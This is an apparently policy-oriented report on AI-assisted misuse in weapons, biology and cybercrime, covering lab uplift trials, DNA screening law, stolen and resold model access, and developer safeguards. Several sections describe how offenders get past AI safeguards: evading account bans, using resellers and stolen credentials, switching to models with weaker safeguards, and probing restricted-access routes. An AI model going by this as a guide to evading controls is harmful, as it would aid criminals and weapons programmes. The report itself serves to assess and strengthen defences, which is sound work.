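A group in northern Yemen was working on guided rockets and missiles. It used Claude in place of software engineers and ran several copies at once. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

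The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude to help work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, though it could see only part of the programme.

An agent can revise software in hours, but the group has to build and launch another rocket to find out whether the revision works. Suppose each round of development takes 30 days of software work and 30 days of building and testing. If agents do the software work ten times faster, a round takes 33 days instead of 60. The group can then run almost twice as many tests a year, and even if the software work took no time, the number would only double. That could still matter a great deal, because engineers learn from failed tests.

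A team of Russian freelancers developed software for a swarm of attack drones, tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic doesn't report that the swarm ever flew.

These cases are good evidence that AI can replace some of a weapons programme's engineers. They are weaker evidence that a programme needs existing hardware and expertise, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report. Someone who lacked both and failed even after asking Claude for help would probably not appear in it. Anthropic's tests show models improving steadily at simulated weapons tasks, but a simulation doesn't show whether anyone could build the result.

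Getting parts is a separate stage. In another of the six cases, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look for foreign suppliers of goods with both civilian and military uses, and to write the paperwork. Each request looked ordinary by itself, which made the activity hard for Anthropic to recognise. Claude saved the manager clerical work, but the manager still had to buy the goods from companies that could refuse to sell them. Suppliers can ask who the final customer is, and export control authorities can stop a shipment.

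### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps people do the physical work in biology. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that stood in for work with both medical and harmful uses.

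The researchers assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of the rate without AI, or raising it to 2.6 times that rate.

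The trial was imprecise because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 86%. The best guess is therefore that the AI models tested give a modest benefit, though they may give none, and a very large benefit looks unlikely.

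AI seems to have made it easier for beginners to start the tasks and get partway through, but almost everyone still failed the hardest ones. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of people completed the step with AI than without it. In the task with the clearest difference, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average.

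Tests on a computer show a much bigger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds. The gain disappeared in a test that required long answers, where novices scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it.

Models were already outperforming specialists on such questions before the laboratory trial began. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That knowledge evidently didn't carry over to novices in the laboratory, but the trial's main result doesn't show why.

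### Missing skill or bad advice

One explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that they needed to see the work done. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

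Another explanation is that the AI models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. They looked closely at one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method on a computer before starting the physical work.

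Poor hands-on skill may explain fewer of the failures at this task than the original analysis suggested. In that analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones and 12 succeeded, a success rate of 21% at the physical step. But according to the notebooks, many people had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and 31 of the 60 used the wrong materials or the wrong method in their last attempt. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate at the physical step may have been as high as 41%.

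If that rate had held for all 60, about 25 would have succeeded with correct plans, roughly twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, bad advice was clearly part of the problem, and better models can fix that part. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

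In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also question how much the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse. They argue that people use “tacit knowledge” for skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They believe that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, so an attacker's inexperience is a weak defence.

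The trial gives this argument some support. Hong and colleagues had expected one task to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without AI succeeded at it. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks after eight weeks of practice. Jia and colleagues point out that American universities award more than 130,000 biology degrees a year, but those students had teachers, so their number doesn't show how quickly someone can learn alone and in secret.

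The need for hands-on skill probably limits a novice with two months more than a determined person with two years. The trial couldn't test this because all participants stopped after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need to run longer.

Automation could reduce the need for such skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn a written request into an experiment and coordinate the equipment that runs it. People still built and supplied the laboratory and handled some equipment failures. The skill was still necessary, but the person requesting the experiment no longer had to have it. If such laboratories serve outside customers, their operators will be able to check who is requesting an experiment and why.

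OpenAI has begun to test agents on laboratory work in simulation. Its system card for GPT-6.2, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), describes a harmless project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the project, operate simulated instruments and recover from mistakes without human help. OpenAI hasn't yet decided what result would be worrying. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few offenders would have.

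The novices in the trial likewise didn't have to find a laboratory or buy materials, and they did the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project. Even if AI had made them competent at laboratory work, they could still fail at other stages of a real project.

Forecasters seem to have taken such limits into account. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is a judgement about a hypothetical result, but it implies that the danger would increase less than novices' success in the laboratory.

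### Experts and newer models

The trial provides little evidence about people who already have training. An expert can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and do the physical work without help. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

Anthropic's September report describes five biology cases in which the users were working scientists, closer to experts than to novices. They used Claude for research that could have harmful as well as medical uses, though Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. One user had a Claude model draft a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design, in about an hour. Another spent weeks planning research with two of Anthropic's weaker models, which mostly saved the user clerical work.

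These scientists generally had institutional support, so AI saved time for people who could already do much of the work. Anthropic doesn't consider the cases evidence that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. An AI developer can't easily tell from a technical question whether the person asking wants to make a medicine or a weapon. Laboratories, funders and governments know more about who is doing the research and why.

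Developers have become less reassuring as their models have improved. Anthropic says its 2025 models were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can't say the same of its current ones. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic judges that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. For a novel weapon, the limiting factor is rare expert talent, which Anthropic believes, with some uncertainty, the model can't replace.

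The evidence for the second judgement is thin. In a review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, MCNAIR points out that it depends mostly on evaluations by people, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, the result may depend heavily on who took part and how well they used the model.

OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capability, below their "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to play an adversary without specialised knowledge who was looking for dangerous ideas. They found that GPT-6.2 Astra struggled to combine known concepts into new threats, according to the system card, which Turner quotes. They deliberately used short, open-ended prompts,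 so the test doesn't show how much the model could help an expert who knew what to ask.

Independent tests show high scores but no large recent improvement. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for human experts. The model scored only three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on that test and did worse than it on two others. Models already outscored experts on such questions in 2025, but novices who used them in the laboratory that year gained little. A trial of current models with people who have some training would be much more informative than another rise in these scores.

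Whether hands-on skill, materials and testing still limit a biological project depends on who is running it. All three probably still limit a novice working alone, though the evidence on skill comes from AI models more than a year old. A trained scientist at an institution already has the skill and perhaps the materials, and is more likely to be limited by rare expertise, the time experiments take and the institution's oversight.

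### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Access to materials is the easiest of these limits for an outsider to enforce. Many researchers design genetic sequences on a computer and order the DNA from a company that makes it. The company can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate reason to want it.

Such a check works the same way whether the customer got help from a hosted AI model, an open-weight model or a textbook. It also applies to people who already have laboratory skills. ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a briefing from a group that campaigns for mandatory screening, estimates that about 100,000 people worldwide can already engineer a virus capable of causing a pandemic. If that is even roughly right, relying on a shortage of skill would not stop the most capable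 people.

Screening DNA orders is a dependable barrier only if every supplier does it. In January 2026, ARI reported that American law didn't require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their orders. It quoted the head of Twist Bioscience, a large supplier, who said the vast majority of companies were good actors but some were not. Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for checks their competitors can skip.

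A US Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to regulate the security of DNA synthesis. Suppliers would have to screen orders and verify customers' identities. Inspectors would audit them and test their screening with unannounced trial orders. The rules would also cover companies that sell machines for making DNA. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, civil penalties could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for others.

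The bill has support but has made little visible progress. AEI, an American think tank that favours universal screening, says the idea has rare bipartisan momentum. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, endorses the bill and says screening can reduce risk in the near term. But the American Institute of Physics lists only the bill's introduction, on 29 January, and PolicyRisk still gave its status as "introduced" in July, when the proposed duty to screen was not law.

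Even a universal rule would need updating as AI improves. SecureBio has found that advanced models without safeguards can weaken the protection from current screening software, although the versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with full safeguards refused every request to do so. Checks on the customer don't depend on that software, so they would still be useful if it missed something.

Customer checks are less useful against a government programme, which may have its own equipment or order through a respectable institute. The scientists in Anthropic's cases might well have passed such checks, since they had real institutions and plausible research aims. The checks are therefore most likely to stop individuals and small groups without such affiliations.

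## Access to capable models

Companies that run AI models on their own servers can refuse suspicious customers, just as companies that sell synthetic DNA can. Once agents do most of the work in an intrusion or a fraud, the offender needs reliable access to a capable model, so getting that access becomes a step in the project. Offenders have other ways to get a model besides going through a few careful developers, so this step is not a chokepoint.

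### Where offenders get their models

| Route | Who can interrupt it |
|---|---|
| An ordinary account | The developer |
| Credentials stolen from a paying customer | The customer, its cloud provider and the developer |
| An unauthorised reseller | The developer, and any firm that handles the reseller's payments |
| An open-weight model | Nobody, once the offender runs a private copy |

Many offenders get access to capable models by signing up for an account. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 80% had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These users were no riskier on average than those who only used the chat interface, so restricting access to agent software would miss many dangerous users.

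Resellers sell model access to people the developer has banned or doesn't accept as customers. The dating network, some of the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases and several Chinese AI companies relied on resellers. Buyers can't be sure what they are getting. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Claude credentials to sell to other resellers.

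### Why thieves want AI credentials

Some criminal groups now steal only AI credentials. Anthropic observes that an offender can sell a stolen credential, use it to get computing power at someone else's expense, and use it to hide their identity, because the activity appears to come from the credential's owner.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attacks in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, $100,000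 would pay for almost 1,200 attempts. However, much of the stolen usage probably goes to people who just want cheap AI, so the bills don't show how many attacks were run with stolen access.

In one of Google's cases, a reseller charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use and shifted almost $1 million in costs to a single victim (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). The reseller would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that bill itself.

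Some criminals specialize in trading access to AI systems. Decoy systems run by the company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine reports that the campaign involved three linked groups, which between them found, checked and sold this access. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that another security company, Bitsight, found stolen credentials powering an autonomous hacking tool that criminals sell on forums.

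Selling stolen AI access also avoids part of the cash-out problem, because the thief doesn't have to move money out of the victim's account. But a reseller with many customers has to accept many payments, as the spam shops did. Payment firms may therefore be able to intervene, although it is unclear how easily a reseller could switch to another firm.

Customers can guard this stage too. Sugue lists spending caps, limits on which models a credential can use, and stronger login checks. Companies that don't use AI also need to watch for unauthorized AI use, because in several of Google's cases the intruders switched on AI services that the victim had never used.

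### What developers control

Anthropic's most capable models have classifiers, automatic filters that block prohibited requests such as developing ransomware or removing data in bulk. Other requests could come from either an attacker or a defender. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic handles the riskier of these through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals continue such work.

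Account bans usually take effect more slowly than filters that act on each request. Anthropic describes break-ins that took two to three hours, while one group used a stolen credential for about three weeks. A ban that takes several days may prevent the offender's next attack, but only a per-request filter is fast enough to stop a three-hour attack.

Anthropic can also require users to prove their identity if it detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. Such checks may not stop professionals, since the criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies had already automated the process of completing identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces.

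The strictest control is to withhold a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Fewer people can then misuse it, but each organisation with access becomes a target. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes, which give approved professionals abilities that other users don't get.

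Anthropic nevertheless considers such programmes essential in biology. In two of its cases, classifiers hardly interfered with research on compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and it says no classifier can reliably tell what an expert intends in such work. It concludes that developers can safely offer the strongest biological abilities only to trusted users, with checks on their institutions and enough stored data to notice misuse. The developer then has to decide which institutions to trust, which is hard when a state-backed laboratory may do both medical and military research.

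### How well the controls work

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission).

That record covers a short period. On 23 June, US officials were still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The public therefore had access to Fable for little more than two of the nine months that Anthropic's report covers, and few people had access to Mythos. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detects.

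Individual cases show more directly that the controls hindered offenders. A criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model and never succeeded. A scientist spent weeks planning research with two weaker Claude models because classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that relying on the weaker models greatly reduced how much Claude helped the scientist.

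Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, also ran into Fable's safeguards while trying to copy the security skills of leading American models before releasing GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, the safeguards hampered Zhipu so much that it gave up on Fable. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because they thought these had weaker safeguards. One developer's precautions may therefore achieve little if a comparable model is easier to misuse.

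Anthropic has had less success in keeping banned users away. In May 2026, it banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models, but the operator was back within days. The Chinese company Alibaba lost a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Alibaba's purpose was to train its own models, not to attack anyone, but the case shows that a well-resourced user can evade bans on a large scale.

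These controls therefore seem to affect which model offenders can use more than whether they can use one. For many crimes, a weaker model is good enough. Every cyber offender in Anthropic's report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, including the lone attacker who broke into at least 14 political and media organisations. Restricting the strongest models probably matters most for work that weaker ones can't do, such as finding new flaws in well-defended software.

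According to Martin, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says AI has reduced attackers' costs largely because they can combine attack frameworks such as ARTEX with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which software uses a model.) This is the strongest official evidence that limits on access don't stop ordinary attacks, although the NCSC doesn't say what share of attackers used each source.

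Most of the evidence in favour of the controls comes from Anthropic's assessment of its own safeguards, and the company competes with the Chinese developers it accuses of copying its models. Outsiders have confirmed parts of its account. Google's incidents show that criminals steal and resell AI access on a large scale. In September, the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency jointly accused Chinese AI companies of "systematic" distillation of American models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra refused to help weaken DNA screening, which is independent evidence that another developer's safeguards can work.

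This outside evidence doesn't show how often a persistent offender gets past the safeguards on the strongest models. Independent testers could measure this by trying to get past them for weeks with the resources of a real criminal group. The prices criminals charge for access might also offer a rough check. If access to Fable sold for far more than $60 a month, that would suggest the controls had made it scarce. But sellers may not have what they advertise, a problem Florêncio and Herley also noted with stolen bank passwords.

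### How long the lead lasts

Controls on hosted models matter less once an open-weight model can do the same work. AISI points out that after releasing such a model, the developer can't monitor private copies, ban their users or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, had few safeguards. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, it refused none of the offensive security tasks or biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

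In July, AISI compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, with closed models, which people can use only through services that the developer controls. On 70 tests of single security skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On AISI's simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months between open-weight and closed models. AISI says it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly because it didn't adapt its tests to get the best performance from them.

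AISI estimated in February that the length of security tasks AI models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that leading closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. But open-weight models are cheaper to run. An attempt on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the two Claude models.

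Other measurements give similar or longer lags. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found in October that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's security index. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests of various abilities and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models if developers train them on similar questions.

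These lags give a rough idea of when an open-weight model might match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

| Measurement | Lag | Expected match with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, single security skills | 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI, simulated company network | Almost 7 months | November 2026 |
| Lee and Barry, security index | 6–7 months | October to November 2026 |
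| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests of general ability | 8–10 months | December 2026 to February 2027 |

The earlier dates may be too early, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind that trend, they will take 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, which puts the date between March and June 2027.

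Official tests in the summer also found a large gap. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for security tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In July, CAISI and the UK's AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench. A score gap can't be converted directly into months, but one this large makes it look unlikely that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview as early as August.

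Restricted access will probably keep abilities like those of Mythos Preview from most offenders until some time between late 2026 and mid-2027. The October result doesn't narrow that range much. Counting back six to seven months from its publication gives March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may have been close to that level or still at the level of earlier models. The estimate covers only security skills. SaferAI found a lag of a few months in biology too, but an offender with a capable model would still need materials and a laboratory.

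Better account controls could lengthen closed models' lead over open-weight models, because some open-weight developers train their models on closed models' answers. In Anthropic's research, a model trained this way gained dangerous security or biology skills even when the copied exchanges hardly touched on those subjects. Blocking only the dangerous questions would therefore not stop developers from copying those skills.

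AISI describes the lead as time for defenders to prepare, so the lead's value depends on how much they get done. Almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of the findings Anthropic had reported to them.

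## Whether safeguards should target the stages that remain hard

Once agents can do most of a harmful project, it seems sensible to put safeguards at the stages they can't do, provided five conditions hold. The project must need the stage, and the stage must stay hard. Defenders must recognise it in time and be able to guard it without burdening many legitimate users. Offenders must also have no easy way round it.

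The argument for targeting the hard stage is strongest when that stage limits how many cases an offender can handle. Suppose agents bring a gang 5,000 interested victims a week, but the gang has only five money mules, each able to move one payment. A filter that stops 90% of the gang's messages leaves 500 victims, and the gang still completes five frauds, though it has fewer rich victims to choose from. If banks freeze three of the mules' accounts, it completes two.

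Defenders get no such advantage from a stage that is hard only because attempts often fail there. Halving the chance of success at any stage, easy or hard, halves an attempt's overall chance of success. In that case, a safeguard's cost and the number of offenders it affects matter more than how hard the stage is.

### Three projects that test the premises

In one hypothetical case, a gang wants to steal a company's data for extortion and hopes to go unnoticed until it has the data. In another, a fraudster with a fake investment scheme has to get a large payment past the banks. In a third, a small group with no institutional backing wants to make a biological weapon and plans to order synthetic DNA.

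The fraudster fails without the payment, and the weapon builders need a source of material. Nuclear weapons are an even clearer case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, lists access to fissile material and specialised equipment among the physical barriers to a working weapon.

The data thieves' need for stealth is less certain, because an agent that gets noticed can still succeed if it finishes before anyone responds. In December, the FBI advised organisations to automate basic containment, so that their systems immediately revoke compromised credentials and isolate affected machines, and staff review the decision afterwards. How quickly defenders respond therefore partly determines whether stealth is a bottleneck.

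Whether a stage stays hard as models improve depends on why it is hard. Avoiding detection takes skill, and a better model may be more skilled at it. A bank transfer or a DNA order needs another party's agreement, which a better model can't supply. But the model may help an offender deceive that party, and one criminal has already automated the process of completing exchanges' identity checks.

The three guards also have different amounts of time. According to the FBI, the signs of an agent include deciding faster than people, rapidly changing requests that fail and using new credentials as soon as it finds them. The FBI's list of warning signs includes 102 internet addresses, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). The FBI cautions that cloud providers may since have reassigned such addresses to harmless customers, so behaviour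 is probably the more durable sign. In the fastest break-ins, defenders have less than three hours to notice it.

A bank has to act before the money becomes unrecoverable, often while a deceived customer insists the payment is genuine. A DNA supplier can hold an order until it finishes its checks, but a well-disguised customer may look like any other scientist.

The burden a safeguard places on legitimate users depends heavily on how rare offenders are among the people it checks. Suppose a bank's check catches 90% of fraudulent payments and wrongly stops 1% of honest ones. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, the bank stops about 111 honest payments for every fraud it catches. If it checks only large transfers to new recipients, and one in 200 of those is fraudulent, it stops about two honest payments for every fraud it catches. The narrower check misses frauds outside that group, but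 customers are much more likely to tolerate it.

Strict controls on nuclear material affect very few lawful buyers, but many researchers order synthetic DNA, and each extra check delays some of them. The harm from mistaken automatic containment also varies widely. An employee who wrongly loses a login can get it back in minutes, but wrongly isolating a hospital's records system could harm patients. Organisations can limit this harm by automating the actions that are easiest to reverse and leaving the others to staff with the authority to act quickly.

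### When offenders go round a safeguard

Evidence from crime prevention weakens the common objection that offenders will go elsewhere if any one stage is guarded. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Displacement was the exception, and where it occurred, it was on average smaller than the project's benefit. Sometimes crime also fell where the project had changed nothing, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

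The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* groups the evaluations' results by what the offenders changed. Some evaluations checked for several kinds of displacement, so there are more checks than evaluations.

| What offenders might change | Checks | Showed displacement | Showed diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
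| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion were equally common overall only because almost half the checks concerned place. In the other 300, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. Those checks are more relevant to online crime, because an online intruder can attack a company on another continent as easily as one next door. The review is therefore less reassuring about agents than its overall figures suggest.

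The percentages also reflect only whether two reviewers found evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion in each evaluation, not how much crime moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises using them only as a general guide. They may be too low, because researchers can't follow offenders who switch to a crime that is harder to detect, such as internet fraud (the Center's example).

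According to the Center, displacement depends on offenders' motivation, their familiarity with the alternatives and their opportunities to use them. Career criminals and people who want money are more likely to look for an alternative than casual offenders. The spam sellers fit this pattern. In 79% of the cases where they lost an account because of a complaint, they later made a successful sale, usually through a different bank. But blocking one kind of money-driven crime doesn't always lead offenders to another. New identification rules in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that offenders had switched to the other crimes the researchers considered.

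Agents could make displacement easier. Offenders usually prefer methods they already know, and even highly motivated offenders need time to learn new ones. An agent that can already use many methods would remove much of that delay. Agents may also reduce diffusion, which happens partly because offenders overestimate how far a new safeguard reaches. Someone who can test hundreds of targets with little effort will soon find out where it ends. These are inferences from research on offline crime, not measured effects of AI.

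A safeguard can be useful even when it displaces many offenders to other methods. If banks block 100 frauds and the offenders complete 70 of them another way, the banks have still prevented 30, and the other 70 may have taken longer or earned less. Counting only blocked attempts would overstate the number prevented as 100. To get a better estimate, a bank or supplier could track what blocked offenders do next, as McCoy and colleagues did with the spam sellers.

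Software is a poor place for a safeguard because offenders can keep using copies after the developer withdraws it, as they did with ARTEX. They can't copy a bank's approval or a shipment of material in the same way.

### A limit that moves before the safeguard is ready

Safeguards for a hard stage take time to design, approve and install, and agents may have mastered the stage by then. When OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025, it judged that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. Less than 17 months later, in September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's highest cyber level.

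OpenAI had not finished preparing for that level. The 2025 framework specifies no safeguards for a Critical model and requires the company to halt further development until it has specified them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, reported that many Astra workloads were on hold until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI could pause its own work while it caught up, but banks and parliaments have no way to make offenders wait.

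AISI estimated in February that the length of security tasks models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, models would be handling tasks about 34 times as long by the time a safeguard that takes two years to introduce came into effect, compared with about 16% longer for one that takes a month. Introducing safeguards quickly therefore matters most when they rely on agents lacking a skill.

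The objection is weaker at stages that depend on someone else's agreement. Card networks' complaint rules still worked against technically skilled spam sellers, because the sellers couldn't take card payments without a bank. A DNA screening law could take years to pass, but a weapon builder would still need a supplier by then. But the people who run such checks would have to keep testing them against newer models, which could be better at deception.

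### Harm that grows while the limit holds

A hard final stage limits what offenders earn, but victims often suffer before an offender reaches that stage. In the ransomware attack of June 2026, nobody had stored the decryption keys, so the victim would probably have lost the data whether or not it paid. A safeguard at the cash-out stage does not directly prevent such damage.

Suppose each data theft costs the victim $50,000 in repairs and lost work, and one victim in ten also pays a $100,000 ransom. Ten thefts then cost the victims $600,000, and the ransom is a sixth of that. If exchanges blocked every ransom but agents tripled the number of thefts, the victims' losses would rise to $1.5 million even though the thieves earned nothing.

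The usual reply, that thieves who earn nothing will stop, is plausible in the long run, but reducing profits is a weaker deterrent when agents make attempts cheap. If an attempt earns $500 on average and costs $400 in skilled work, a safeguard that cuts earnings by more than 20% makes it unprofitable. If agents reduce the cost to $50, the safeguard has to cut earnings by more than 90%. Weak safeguards at the cash-out might have deterred many offenders before agents became cheap, but may no longer do so.

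Fraud can grow quickly while cashing out still takes effort. According to PPC Land, Americans reported to the FBI's complaint centre that they lost $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before. Complaints that mentioned AI made up 2% of all complaints and 4% of the losses. Even if none of those losses would have happened without AI, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase, although victims often don't notice AI.

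Disruption is an even less reliable measure. Skinner notes that officials blamed technical faults for most of the widespread American technology outages in autumn 2026, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident.

Spies and saboteurs weaken the argument for chokepoints further, because they don't need to collect money from their victims. Safeguards at the cash-out stage suit profit-driven crimes such as investment fraud, where the main harm is the money taken. When the break-in causes most of the harm, defenders have to stop the intruder earlier.

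### The case for guarding the cheap stages

A rival view is that organisations should concentrate on the stages agents have made easy, such as finding an old software flaw or trying a stolen password. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which Martin summarises, Britain's NCSC judges that established practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. It named six attack frameworks, including ARTEX, and observed that "different tools come and go", but fixing the underlying weakness protects against all six. CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* reports similar advice from the FBI, whose officials stressed the basics and more frequent patching.

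With this approach, a company can change its passwords and update its software without waiting for a bank, a supplier or an AI developer. These measures also work against a spy who doesn't need to cash out.

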